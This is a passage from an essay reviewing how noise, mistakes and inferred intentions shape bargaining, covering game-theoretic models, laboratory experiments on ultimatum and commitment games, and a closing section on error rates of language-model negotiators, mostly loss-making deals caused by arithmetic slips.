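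When two such agents played each other for 5,000 rounds, both cooperated in about 80 percent of rounds at 5 percent noise, 60 percent at 10 percent noise and 25 percent at 15 percent noise. The agents were no worse at recognising slips at the highest noise level. They still forgave two defections in five rounds, and a partner who meant to cooperate would exceed that number less than 3 percent of the time. But when an agent did misread a slip, it retaliated deliberately. The other correctly recognised the retaliation as deliberate and responded in kind, and both learned to expect hostility. As a result, the probability that good intentions would last five rounds fell from 61 to 26 percent.

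Cooperation did not collapse against Tit-for-Tat, a program that copies the other side's previous move. It still declined with noise, but Tit-for-Tat has no beliefs that could deteriorate. Cooperation also declined gradually between agents that took every move at face value, and at 15 percent noise these pairs scored higher than pairs of agents that inferred intentions. It is uncertain whether this carries over to bargaining, because bargainers can choose among many offers, stop once they agree and ask each other what they meant. They also seldom know the true rate of error.

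*Accident or Intention* (Au and Nau, 2006) takes an older approach that doesn't use explicit probabilities. It starts with a story from the First World War, in which German artillery suddenly fired a salvo during an informal truce between British and German infantry. A German soldier climbed onto his parapet to apologise and blamed the Prussian gunners. The apology worked because the German infantry had kept the peace until then, which gave the British reason to believe him or, in Bayesian terms, a favourable prior.

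Au and Nau's program played the same kind of prisoner's dilemma with 10 percent noise. It looked for fixed rules in the other side's behaviour, such as "cooperates whenever I cooperated", and accepted a rule only after several consistent examples. When a move broke a rule, the program kept using the rule and counted further violations. A move that fitted the rule reset the count to zero. The program treated the other side's behaviour as changed only when the count exceeded four.

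Runs of slips are common in long games, so a threshold of four is less patient than it may seem. Over 200 rounds with 10 percent noise, the probability of at least two slips in a row is 84 percent, of at least three 16 percent, and of at least four 1.8 percent. In a 2005 competition with 165 entries, the program came third, behind two programs from teams whose other entries sacrificed their own scores to help them.

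Au and Nau acknowledge that a "hypocrite" could exploit the program by cooperating most of the time and defecting now and then, because the program would treat each defection as noise. A seller could exploit a forgiving buyer in the same way, by occasionally demanding 70 and apologising for a typing error whenever the buyer objects.

A statistical test can detect this with enough observations. In *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) developed tests that an observer can check after every round and stop at any time without raising the rate of false alarms. In the version for a known normal strategy, the observer starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each move by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that move under a suspected deviation divided by its probability under the normal strategy. If the player follows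 the normal strategy, the score has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20.

Suppose a seller normally demands 70 in 5 percent of her negotiations, counting bluffs and slips, and a marketplace suspects she now does so in 20 percent of them. Each demand for 70 multiplies the score by 4, and any other demand multiplies it by 0.84. Three demands for 70 in a row would raise the score to 64 and set off the alarm. If the suspicion is correct, the alarm takes a little over 20 negotiations on average. If her rate has risen only to 10 percent and the test is set to detect that increase, the alarm takes about 145 negotiations. In general, detection time grows with the inverse square of the deviation, so a hypocrite who deviates half as much can go undetected about four times as long.

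Another version of the test, which does not require the normal strategy, checks whether a player keeps passing up moves that would have had higher payoffs. The observer must therefore know those payoffs, which is hard in a negotiation because one side's value for the deal is often private. Both versions need repeated play, so they suit a marketplace with thousands of similar sales much better than a buyer facing one seller.

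The alarm also tests only the normal strategy and uses no prior. Suppose only one seller in 1,000 ever changes her behaviour in the suspected way. A score of 20 then raises the odds that this seller has changed from 1:999 to about 1:50. Even if she has, the cause could be a new commitment, a new habit of bluffing or a wrong number in her software, since each would make 70 more frequent.

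## How noise changes what bargainers do

A buyer's policy towards mistakes affects how many odd demands he hears. Suppose the seller of the machine expects 250 but asks for 270, and blames a typing error if the buyer objects. If one buyer in ten accepts and pays the extra 20, the trick earns her 2 on average. As long as buyers always forgive the error, she loses nothing by trying, so every seller has a reason to do the same.

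To stop her, the buyer can sometimes walk away despite the apology, so that she loses the 50 she would have gained. If r is the probability that he leaves after objecting, the trick no longer pays when

0.9 × r × 50 > 0.1 × 20,

so r must be above 4.4 percent. Each walkout also costs the buyer 50, and some of them hit sellers who really did mistype. Where the two can still haggle, a discount of a little over 2 after each apology would deter her just as well. But some bargainers can only accept or refuse, and they may not see exactly what the other side has taken.

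### Claims that are hard to see

*Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2023) models a claimant who demands an amount x out of a surplus of 100 and a responder who sees a noisy signal of x, then accepts or refuses. If the responder accepts, the claimant gets x and the responder gets 100 − x; otherwise both get nothing. For example, a factory chooses how much to pollute, and a regulator with imperfect measurements decides whether to shut it down.

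The noise here is observation noise. A claim of 50 may look like 51, but if the responder accepts, the claimant still gets 50. Any claim can produce any signal, though larger claims tend to produce higher ones. The claimant can also claim more than 100, which would leave a responder who accepts worse off than with no deal.

The two sides cannot always agree, even though they know each other's preferences. If the responder accepted after every signal, the claimant would take as much as she could, and he would do better to refuse. If he expects her to take exactly 90, he gains 10 by accepting, so he dismisses any higher signal as noise and always accepts. But then she would take more than 90. The same argument rules out every claim below 100, and he would always refuse a claim he knew to be above 100. That leaves a claim of exactly 100, which makes him indifferent between accepting and refusing,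 so he is willing to accept after low signals and refuse after high ones.

He must refuse often enough that she does not want to take more. If she adds 1 to her claim, she gains 1 whenever he accepts, but he becomes slightly less likely to accept, which could cost her the whole 100. In equilibrium these two effects balance. With normally distributed noise, let σ be its standard deviation as a fraction of the surplus, and let z be the number of standard deviations by which the responder's cutoff exceeds 100. The condition is

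Φ(z) = φ(z)/σ,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and φ(z) is its density there. Φ(z) is also the probability that he accepts. Solving the equation gives:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Highest signal he accepts | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102.7 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 116.9 | 4.5% |
| 30 | 129.0 | 16.7% |
| 100 | 69.7 | 62% |

When the noise is moderate, he accepts some signals above 100 because he knows that she took exactly 100. He also knows this when he refuses a signal of 120, and he refuses only because she would take more than 100 if he never refused.

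A more forgiving cutoff would cost him money. If he accepted every signal up to 150 when the standard deviation is 10, she would do best to take about 132, and he would lose 32 whenever he accepted. If his cutoff were a strict 100, she would take only 84. But once he expected 84, he would gain 16 by accepting, whatever the signal, so he would not carry out the threat to reject signals above 100.

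If the claimant can openly hand over enough cash, she can solve the problem by taking the maximum and paying the other bargainer back the excess. He then always accepts. Merely assuring him that her claim is modest would not work, because she would say the same after making a large claim.

The model also has equilibria in which the claimant takes too much and the responder always refuses. Wolitzky focuses on the equilibrium with the most agreement, partly because it approaches the ordinary ultimatum game as the noise disappears. It is also the only one that remains if the responder cares slightly about the signal itself, as a regulator might if this month's emissions partly predict next month's. With another small change, in which the responder's gain from accepting also varies at random for unrelated reasons, the only equilibrium without randomised claims has the claimant taking as much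 as she can.

### Clear offers and repeated claims

In the one-shot game, only the claimant loses from the noise. She expects a payoff of 95.5 when the standard deviation is 10 and 83.3 when it is 30, while the responder gets nothing either way. The claimant would therefore give up some of her payoff to make her claim easier to see.

The responder can do better if the two meet repeatedly and both see the signals. Suppose the claimant is expected to take 50, and the responder is expected to refuse whenever the signal exceeds a set level. He is tempted to accept despite a high signal, since accepting gives him 50. But she also sees the signal, and if he accepts, she takes everything from then on and he always refuses. His refusals may also lead to permanent conflict, which discourages her from taking more than 50. If both are patient and very high signals are strong enough evidence of a large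 claim, such strategies can support almost any division.

If only the responder sees the signals, the claimant cannot tell whether he has ignored a bad one. She then takes all 100 whenever there is any chance that he will accept, although patient players can make refusals rare. Wolitzky proves this for strategies that depend only on publicly known events and, for the responder, the current signal, so more complicated strategies might help the responder. Still, the result gives victims of cyberattacks a reason to publicise the attacks, which firms and governments often prefer to hide.

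Publicity does not help forever if a refusal is irreversible, as when it starts a war. The probability that conflict has broken out then approaches 100 percent over time, because if refusals eventually became rare enough to avoid this, the claimant could take the maximum from then on with little risk.

When the players take turns making offers, as in Rubinstein's game, each gains from making clear offers and from being bad at reading the other's. A simpler game, in which offers are sometimes lost, shows why. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no losses, whoever makes the offer asks for 52.6 out of 100. If a fifth of the buyer's offers are lost, the seller can ask for 62.1, because the buyer does worse by refusing when his counteroffer may not reach her. When the buyer makes the offer, he can ask for only 44.1. Wolitzky suggests that a firm with skilled lawyers and a busy chief executive may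 have this advantage, since its own contracts are clear and everyone knows that it pays little attention to counteroffers.

Allowing counteroffers can also make refusals much more common. In the one-shot game, a refused proposer loses all 100. With counteroffers, a discount factor of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 10 for both sides, each player asks for about 55.6 in the symmetric equilibrium. A refused proposer then loses only about 15.6, because the talks continue. This weakens the threat of refusal, so the responder has to refuse about 40 percent of the time instead of 4.5 percent.

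### Errors that change the deal

Execution noise leaves the buyer better off than observation noise does. Suppose the seller makes a single offer, and her typing errors, again with a standard deviation of 10, change the price that the buyer would actually pay. He sees the final price and accepts whenever it leaves him something. If she aimed for the whole surplus, half of her offers would be too high, so she aims for 83. The deal fails 4.5 percent of the time, as often as with observation noise, because her best aim satisfies the same equation. But the buyer gets about 17 on average instead of nothing, because he can see which of her demands are too high and needs no threat to refuse them.

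Errors can also help select one outcome among many. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950) proposed modelling the negotiation itself as a game. In the version he published in 1953, two players name their demands simultaneously and receive them if the demands are compatible, but otherwise get nothing. Rasmusen noted that such a game has many equilibria.

Nash narrowed these down by making the players slightly unsure which demands are compatible. Let x and y be their demands, P the probability that the demands are compatible, and k the rate at which P falls as either demand rises. A player who asks for 1 more gains 1 with probability P but risks losing the whole demand, so the best demands satisfy

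P = kx and P = ky.

A player who asked for 70 would lose more from a failed deal than one who asked for 30, and so would have more reason to lower the demand. Both demands must therefore be equal, and they approach 50 as the uncertainty disappears. If the players are not simply maximising money, the same reasoning leads to the Nash bargaining solution.

Critics objected that Nash had tailored this uncertainty to the game. In *A bargaining model where parties make errors*, Carlsson (1991) added random errors to the buyer's bid and the seller's asking price, which is a more natural source of uncertainty. He concluded that an equilibrium of this game also approaches the Nash solution as the errors shrink.

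Van Essen (2014), in *A Simple Bargaining Model where Parties Make Errors*, challenges Carlsson's proof. Errors in Carlsson's model have a limited range, so the ranges of the two reported prices may overlap fully, partly or not at all. Van Essen argues that Carlsson's payoff formulas ignore these cases, and that his derivatives omit terms from the ends of the ranges. The first objection seems too strong, because a single formula covers every case if the probability of an error outside its range is set to zero. The second matters if the probability of an error drops abruptly at the end of the range, as it does when all errors up to some size are equally likely.

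In Van Essen's own version, an intermediary reports the seller's asking price and the buyer's bid, with errors. If the reported bid is at least as high as the reported asking price, the buyer pays the bid and the seller receives the asking price. Suppose the machine is worth 200 to the seller and 300 to the buyer, and the intermediary can be off by up to 5 on each price, with every error equally likely. In the only equilibrium with trade, the seller asks for 246 and the buyer bids 254. This safety margin of 8 costs each of them 4, and about 2 percent of deals still fail. As the errors shrink, both prices approach 250. There are also equilibria without trade, in which the seller asks too much and the buyer bids too little for any deal to happen.

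Small errors therefore select an equal split in this model, whereas Wolitzky's claimant takes everything. The difference comes partly from the type of noise and partly from timing, since Van Essen's players name their prices at the same time. When one side makes a single offer, it keeps most of the surplus even with execution noise, as the seller who aims for 83 does.

### Whether moving first still pays

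Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight amount of observation noise can eliminate the advantage of committing first. A game that Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, used to test his result shows how. They gave the moves neutral names, but in bargaining terms the leader decides whether to commit, and the follower decides whether to yield. The payoffs, in German marks, are (leader first):

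| | Follower yields | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Leader commits | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader does not commit | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower sees the leader's move, he yields when she commits and otherwise stands firm, so she commits and gets 4.80 instead of 3.20. This changes if he sees the wrong move even 1 percent of the time. If he is sure that she will commit, he treats any sign that she hasn't as an error and yields anyway. She can then get 6.40 by not committing, just as a factory can pollute more if the regulator dismisses every bad reading. In the only equilibrium where neither player randomises, she does not commit, he stands firm, and she gets 3.20.

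van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding equilibria in which players randomise. When the follower sees the wrong move 10 percent of the time, one such equilibrium has the leader commit 90 percent of the time. If the follower sees a commitment, he yields. If he sees none, there is an even chance that his observation is wrong, and he stands firm 62.5 percent of the time. That is just often enough to make the leader indifferent between committing and not committing. As the noise disappears, she commits almost always, and the outcome approaches the one with perfect observation.

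Execution noise can restore the value of commitment without deliberate randomising. Suppose the leader always means to commit but sometimes fails by accident. If these failures are more common than the follower's errors of observation, a follower who sees no commitment is probably right, so he should stand firm. The leader then has good reason to commit, provided that the follower's observations are wrong less than a quarter of the time.

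Huck and Müller ran the experiment with students in Berlin, who met a different partner in each round. To create the noise, players drew numbered chips from an urn, and followers received the leader's move in a sealed envelope with a possibly false label. The number of leaders who committed was as follows:

| Noise | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| None, 5 rounds | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
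| 1%, 5 rounds | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, 5 rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, 10 rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

With 10 percent noise, most leaders at first played as Bagwell's result predicts, but they learned to commit. Followers mostly believed the label. In the games with noise, they saw a commitment 212 times and stood firm in only 16 of those cases. Believing the label preserves the value of commitment and costs followers little. Even if every leader committed, a follower who believed the label would lose 1.60 marks each time it was false, or an average of 0.16 marks per round at 10 percent noise.

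The results count against Bagwell's prediction for experienced players, but they do not establish that people play van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium. Followers rarely saw a missing commitment in the later rounds, so their reactions to it are hard to estimate. In *Loss of Commitment?*, Schlag and Oechsler found that most of the learning processes they analysed can still lead to the outcome without commitment, and ten rounds may be too few to see this.

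A small cost of observing the leader's move has a similar effect to noise. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that if the follower must pay such a cost, the leader in many standard games gets no more than if the move were unobservable. Quantal response restores the value of commitment in this case too.

### Passing off a probe as a slip

A seller who wants to test a buyer's limits will prefer a test that looks like an accident. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, study a related problem in cyberwarfare. Several attackers may strike a defender, who sees only a noisy signal of whether an attack happened and who was responsible. She gains from retaliating if she picks the right attacker and loses otherwise.

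If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects the other attackers less after each attack, so they also attack more. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was already a plausible suspect because of its earlier attacks. In an extension of the model, attackers are more likely to imitate rivals who are aggressive or whose attacks are easy to detect and attribute.

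In a negotiation, honest mistakes can provide the same cover. Suppose 3 percent of sellers ask for 270 by accident and 1 percent do so as a probe. Three out of four demands for 270 are then accidental. If faulty software triples the rate of accidents, nine out of ten are. Buyers become more forgiving, which makes probing safer, and a seller who wants to probe will imitate the errors the software is known to make. The analogy is imperfect because attackers respond to each other's behaviour, whereas accidents do not become more common when buyers forgive them.

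Baliga and colleagues show that some improvements in attribution can weaken deterrence, including attempts to be too certain. Suppose a buyer hears 100 odd demands, of which 60 are probes and 40 are slips, and walks away whenever a probe is the likelier explanation. He walks away from all 100. Now a new test exposes 30 of the probes with certainty. He still walks away from those, but the other 70 demands are 30 probes and 40 slips, so he forgives them all. He no longer punishes the 40 honest sellers, but he also leaves half of the probes unpunished, and more sellers may start probing.

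A defender who can commit to a policy in advance can avoid some of these problems. Baliga and colleagues find that she should retaliate more after some signals, but not necessarily all, and may do best to retaliate less when it is especially unclear who attacked. Similarly, a buyer could promise to punish suspicious demands when he can tell fairly well what caused them, and to forgive more of those he cannot explain.

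A bargainer may also make an extreme demand in the hope that the other side will accept it by mistake. *Reinterpreting the meaning of breakdown* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) models bargaining in which players alternate offers, but after each refusal there is a small chance that the offer becomes final and the responder must take it or get nothing. One interpretation is that the responder mistakenly accepts an offer they could have improved by insisting. If each side loses 1 percent per round of delay, a chance of about 2 percent is enough to prevent immediate agreement on Rubinstein's division. The proposer then does better by demanding everything first and making a reasonable offer later. A buyer who hears such a demand may therefore be facing a flexible seller who made it deliberately, hoping the buyer would accept by mistake.

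## How people read surprising offers in experiments

The most common off-equilibrium move in the laboratory is a refusal. Güth and Kocher (2013) report in *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments* that responders in the ultimatum game reject some positive offers. Proposers offer 40 to 50 percent on average, and their most common offer is an equal split. Responders almost always accept an equal split, but the acceptance rate approaches zero for offers below 20 percent. A few responders reject offers of more than half.

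Whether a demand is surprising depends on how the players got their roles. When Werner Güth and Reinhard Tietz auctioned the roles, participants paid about twice as much to be the proposer as to be the responder. Proposers then offered around a third of the total, and hardly any offered an equal split. A demand for 70 out of 100 would have looked ordinary to a responder in that experiment.

### Whether the proposer had a choice

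Blount (1995), in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, compared ordinary ultimatum games with games in which a computer drew the offer at random or an uninvolved third party chose it. Responders who refuse low offers only to punish greed should accept any random offer, while the source should make no difference to those who only dislike unequal shares. Responders were willing to accept significantly lower offers from the random draw than in the ordinary game, but they still refused some of them. They were not willing to accept significantly lower offers when a third party chose, which is hard to explain as anger at the proposer.

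Blount's design had weaknesses. In two of the three treatments, participants made decisions for both roles before learning which one they would play, and in one treatment the proposers did not exist. Theo Offerman later ran an experiment without these problems. Players were 67 percent more likely to reduce another player's payoff when that player had deliberately made a hurtful choice than when a computer had made the same choice.

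Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, kept the offer fixed and changed the alternatives. The proposer could always keep 8 out of 10 and offer 2, but the other available division differed between games. Each of 45 responders decided in advance how to answer every possible offer:

| Proposer's other option (proposer–responder) | Responders who refused 8–2 |
|---|---|
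| 5–5 | 44% |
| 2–8 | 27% |
| None | 18% |
| 10–0 | 9% |

Dislike of inequality cannot explain these differences, because the responder gets 2 and the proposer 8 in every row. Responders apparently judged the offer by what else the proposer could have offered. But nearly a fifth of them refused 8–2 even when the proposer had no other option and so could not have been showing greed. Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, therefore assume that people react to both the outcome and the intention behind it. In their model, an unequal division seems less unkind, but still somewhat unkind, if the other player could not have changed it.

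The same team also varied what a refusal does. In one game the proposer chose between 5–5 and 8–2, and a refusal left both players with nothing; 56 percent refused 8–2. In a second game a refusal took 2 from each player, so 8–2 became 6–0. Refusing could no longer narrow the gap, yet 19 percent still refused. For this group, punishing the proposer must have been worth losing 2 in itself.

Responders also consider what the proposer knew. John Kagel, Chung Kim and Donald Moser had players divide 100 chips that were worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder, so an equal division of the money gave the responder 75 chips. Responders refused unequal divisions much more often when they knew that the proposer knew about the difference in value. If the proposer thought all chips were worth the same, an offer of 50 chips was an honest mistake, and many responders treated it as one.

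### Punishing accidents

In these games the proposer either controls the offer completely or not at all. A slip lies in between, because the player chooses an action but gets a result they didn't intend. Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009) created this situation in an experiment with 180 participants, described in *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game*. In the main version, one player divided $10 by choosing one of three dice to roll. The first die gave the roller everything on four of its six faces, an equal split on one and nothing on the last. The second die usually produced an equal split, and the third usually gave everything to the other player.

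The roller's choice of die showed what they wanted, but the roll determined the outcome. The other player could then add up to $9 to the roller's payoff or subtract up to $9 from it, at no cost. Of 30 such players, 11 responded only to the outcome, 14 to both outcome and intention, and none to intention alone. The other five gave $9 whatever happened. On average, a selfish outcome cost the roller $4.29 compared with an equal split, but choosing the selfish die instead of the fair one cost only $1.47.

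Part of the $4.29 reflects a dislike of unequal payoffs. When the roller had to use a die with equal chances of all three results, a selfish outcome still cost the roller $2.17. The remaining $2.12 appeared only when the roller had some control over the result. Cushman and colleagues suggest that people punish accidents to teach others to be more careful, which makes sense only if those people can influence what happens. Punishing outcomes also protects against someone who lies about their intentions.

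Neither reason applied in this game, because the players met only once and the choice of die could not deceive anyone. The punishers did not mistake bad luck for greed either, since 28 of the 30 explained their guess about the roller's choice by citing the die's most likely result. So a seller who proves she made a mistake may still be punished for it. But punishment was free in this game, and the roll had already settled the division. A buyer who hears a mistaken demand for 270 has lost nothing yet, and might be more tolerant.

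People may use different criteria for punishing someone and for avoiding them. *To Punish or to Leave* adapts the dice game so that some players decide whether to keep their partner for another round instead of adjusting the partner's payoff. Its hypothesis is that punishment depends on both outcome and intention, while partner choice depends only on intention, because intentions predict future behaviour better than accidents do.

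People seem more forgiving when they expect to meet again. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, ran repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which chance reversed one intended move in eight. Players saw their partner's actual move but not the intended one. When cooperation paid well, many retaliated only after two or three defections in a row, and many returned to cooperating after retaliating.

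By Mahadew and Shock's rule, a player facing this much noise should consider a single defection accidental only if they were more than 87.5 percent sure beforehand that their partner meant to cooperate. But leniency can be sensible even below that threshold, because waiting for another defection adds one more bad round, while retaliating against an accident can destroy many good ones. A lenient player may therefore still think the defection was probably deliberate.

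Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the Thought That Counts*, kept the noise but showed players what their partner had intended. Cooperation rose to about the level of games without noise, and most players responded only to intentions, whereas nobody did so in the dice game. One likely reason is that a partner's intention helps to predict the next round, and the dice game had no next round. But when cooperation brought only small gains, some players used an accidental defection to justify defecting themselves.

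### Facing a stubborn opponent

To test reputation, an experimenter has to know how many players are really stubborn. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, therefore put computer players with fixed demands into a laboratory version of Abreu and Gul's game. As the theory predicts, human players imitated the computers. Some other human players opened with demands modest enough to be compatible with the computers' demands. But players made aggressive demands more often than predicted, and conflicts lasted longer than predicted.

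The extra conflict may have arisen because players overestimated how soon their opponents would concede, or because they disliked giving in to an unfair demand. Some players may also have been stubborn themselves, which would mean the experimenters undercounted stubborn players. In a related experiment, players could leave for an outside option. This reduced imitation and brought earlier agreements, as in Compte and Jehiel's model, but only when players shared a belief about which demands were stubborn. Players also left too often, which the experimenters attributed to a preference for fairness.

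Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, studied commitments that were certain to hold. In each of 16 rounds, 288 students in Jena divided €12 with a new partner. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing. In one version, the responder could commit to a minimum share, which the proposer saw before making an offer. A responder who cares only about money, and expects the same of the proposer, should commit to €10, because the proposer then gets €2 with or without an agreement.

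No responder committed to 9. Commitments averaged about 6.4 across this version and another in which both sides could commit. Asking for less than 9 may have been wise, because a proposer who gives in to a commitment to 9 gains only €1, so even slight annoyance could lead to a refusal. If proposers always accept a commitment to 6, a commitment to 9 earns more on average only if they accept it more than two thirds of the time.

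Chlaß and Miettinen also conclude that these responders were less aggressive than proposers in an ordinary ultimatum game, who kept about 60 percent of the €12. That conclusion depends on measuring shares of the €12. The proposer is sure of €2, so only €10 is at stake. Of this €10, proposers in the ultimatum game kept about €5.20, while committed responders asked for €6.40. By this measure the responders were more aggressive, although they still asked for much less than the whole €10.

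Visible commitments also made agreement more likely. In late rounds, the agreement rate was about 21 percentage points higher than in the ultimatum game when only the responder could commit, and about 26 points higher when both players could. Responders in the ultimatum game also set a minimum of roughly €4, but proposers could not see it and sometimes offered less. Some refusals that look like the responder's mistake may therefore result from the proposer guessing the minimum wrong.

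Proposers pay attention to how binding a commitment is. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024), responders chose a minimum share and the cost of backing down from it. Proposers conceded more when that cost was high enough to make the commitment credible, but responders often chose a lower cost that left them free to give way.

### A signal that never came

Stiglitz objected to forward induction on the grounds that if a move conveys information, its absence must too. Guerra, Lavie and Turrini (2025), in *Information-Signaling in Pre-Trial Bargaining*, tested something close to this with 2,041 participants in Britain. A buyer and a seller dispute a defective phone. The defect is worth 150 points with probability two thirds and 50 otherwise, and only the seller knows which. The seller offers a settlement. If the buyer refuses, a trial costs each side 30 points and the seller must also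 pay the defect's value.

In some versions, the seller could attach a penalty to the offer by promising to pay the value of the defect again, to a research fund, if the case went to trial. This promise costs less for a seller whose defect is worth only 50. The human buyers faced a computer seller that always offered 120 for the large defect and 20 for the small one. When the penalty was available, the computer attached it to every offer of 20 and never to an offer of 120.

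Buyers accepted 14 percent of the low offers without a penalty and 19 percent with one. Theory predicts 38 and 68 percent, so the penalty worked as a signal, but weakly. Buyers accepted 92 percent of the high offers when no penalty existed, but only 86 percent when the seller could have attached one and had not. This drop is surprising because a trial could bring the buyer at most 150 − 30 = 120, so refusing a high offer could not gain them anything.

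Guerra and colleagues interpret this as "signaling by omission", in which buyers took the missing penalty as a sign of a weak case. That inference was correct, because the computer omitted the penalty only when the defect was large. The inference also reduced the amount a buyer could expect to lose by refusing. A buyer who still thought the chance of a large defect was two thirds would expect about 87 from a trial and lose 33 by refusing 120, while a buyer who was certain of a large defect would lose nothing. The extra refusals could therefore be ordinary random errors, made more likely by the buyers' changed beliefs, without any wish to penalise the seller.

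The same inference would have been much too strong against human sellers, because most of them left out the penalty whichever defect they had. In the versions where people played the seller, 32 percent of those with the small defect and 24 percent of those with the large one attached the penalty. By Bayes' rule, leaving aside the size of the offer, a missing penalty raises the probability of a large defect only from 67 to 69 percent.

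The 92 percent is unusually high, because people often refuse offers that leave them none of the surplus, and this offer gave buyers no more than they could expect from a trial. Guerra and colleagues suggest that such an offer causes less resentment when it comes from a computer.

### Noise or fairness

In multi-round bargaining, players often refuse an offer and then propose one that is worth less to them. Ochs and Roth (1989), in *An Experimental Study of Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs divide 100 chips over two or three rounds, and the chips lost value after each refusal. Responders refused about 16 percent of first offers. After 81 percent of these refusals, their counteroffer would have given them less money than the offer they had refused.

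Suppose a responder refuses 30 out of 100, and the chips keep 40 percent of their value in the next round. The surplus is now worth 40, so he must ask for more than 75 percent of it to come out ahead. If he asks for 60 percent, he can get only 24. A concern for fairness easily explains this, because he may prefer 24 against the other player's 16 to 30 against 70. A mistake explains it too, because if he refused 30 by accident, he cannot undo it, and 60 percent of what is left may be the best he can hope to get.

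The offers people refuse are only limited evidence of whether they are acting on fairness or making mistakes. Fair-minded responders refuse low offers because those are the most unequal. In a quantal response equilibrium, where mistakes are more common when they cost less, responders also refuse low offers most often, because refusing them costs least. Proposers who foresee this avoid low offers under either explanation.

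The frequency of refusals is more informative. Güth and Kocher argue that noise or confusion cannot explain why people turn down positive offers. They accept that mistakes that lose less money may be more common, but they don't think this could explain the very high refusal rates for substantial but unfair offers. The logit formula supports their argument. In it, a responder who cares only about money and decides after seeing the offer refuses a positive amount less than half the time, however noisy his choices are, so the model cannot produce acceptance rates close to zero.

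Noise affects responders' choices more when they decide in advance because, as Selten saw, a foolish plan costs little if it is unlikely to be tested. If only 2 percent of proposers offer as little as 20, a plan to refuse 20 costs the responder 0.4 on average. With the precision used earlier (λ = 0.2), a responder who faces an offer of 20 refuses it about 2 percent of the time, but one who decides in advance plans to refuse it 48 percent of the time.

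This weakens the evidence from the game with changing alternatives, where responders did plan ahead. If they expected few proposers to choose 8–2 when 5–5 was available, planning to refuse it was a mistake that would cost them little money on average, and noise alone would raise the refusal rate in that game. If that were the explanation, though, people should behave very differently when they respond to a real offer. Two studies compared the methods directly and found no significant difference, according to Cushman and colleagues, but neither used an ultimatum game.

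The Jena experiment provides another way to tell the explanations apart. When both sides could commit, the proposer had no reason to, as in Miettinen and Perea's model, so quantal response predicts that proposers will make lower commitments than responders. But in the final round their commitments were indistinguishable, and nearly everyone asked for 5 or 6 of the €12, a pattern that noise alone does not produce.

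Chlaß and Miettinen think simple inequality aversion also fails, because it does not explain why committed responders stayed so much closer to an equal split than proposers in the ultimatum game did. They prefer theories in which people resent losing options. A commitment to 6 still allows an equal split, but a higher one rules it out, so the proposer may retaliate. They acknowledge that a wish to appear fair would also fit the 50–50 commitments, and that all the explanations they consider may play some part.

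Reputation also makes refusals harder to interpret. A responder who refuses 30 may have made a mistake, may resent the division, or may want a reputation for refusing such offers. Experimenters try to rule out the last motive by keeping players anonymous and changing partners every round. But Cushman and colleagues point out that people may apply habits from repeated dealings even in a game where those habits no longer serve a purpose. A responder who has learned in daily life that giving in invites more demands may refuse 30 from a stranger he will never meet again, and feel only that the offer is unfair.

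## How often AI negotiators make mistakes

When a person refuses an offer of 30 out of 100, an experimenter can only guess whether the refusal was a mistake. Mistakes are easier to identify when a language model negotiates for someone, because the experimenter wrote the prompt that states the model's goal and limits. A move that breaks those instructions is a mistake, whatever caused it.

Researchers can count four kinds of mistake: a model may accept a deal that loses money, make an offer beyond its own limit, take back a concession, or make an invalid move, such as accepting before the other side has offered anything.

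### Deals that lose money

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the basic game, a seller makes a product for 30 per unit and a buyer resells it for 60. The buyer knows whether to expect demand for about 80 units or about 40, and the seller considers both equally likely. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. Both sides are told in the prompt how to calculate profits and not to accept a loss.

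In the main test, two copies of the same model played each other. They reached 2,136 deals, of which 138 lost money for one side:

| Tier | Models | Loss-making deals |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship | GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, Qwen3-32B | 0.6% |
| Baseline | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 19.2% |

The baseline average combines models with very different rates. The rate was 36.2 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 20 percent for Qwen2.5-14B, but only 2.9 percent for Gemini-2.5-Flash, the one baseline model that can reason step by step before it answers. Reasoning may explain the difference, but so may age, because the other two are the oldest models in the test.

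In 109 of the 138 cases, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn. The buyer's calculation is harder, since a seller only multiplies the quantity by 30 while a buyer must allow for unsold units. One buyer offered 2,400 for 40 units, reasoning that this left a small profit. Selling all 40 would have brought in exactly 2,400, and the expected revenue was only about 2,161. In another case, a seller asked 900 for 45 units and assured the buyer that this covered its costs, although they were 1,350. A false statement about costs can therefore be an arithmetic error rather than a lie.

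The flagship models made no mistakes in 720 deals, but their true error rate could still be as high as 0.4 percent. A model that averaged one mistake every 240 deals would have about a 5 percent chance of completing 720 without one. When flagship models from different companies played each other, 3 of 1,440 deals lost money, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller.

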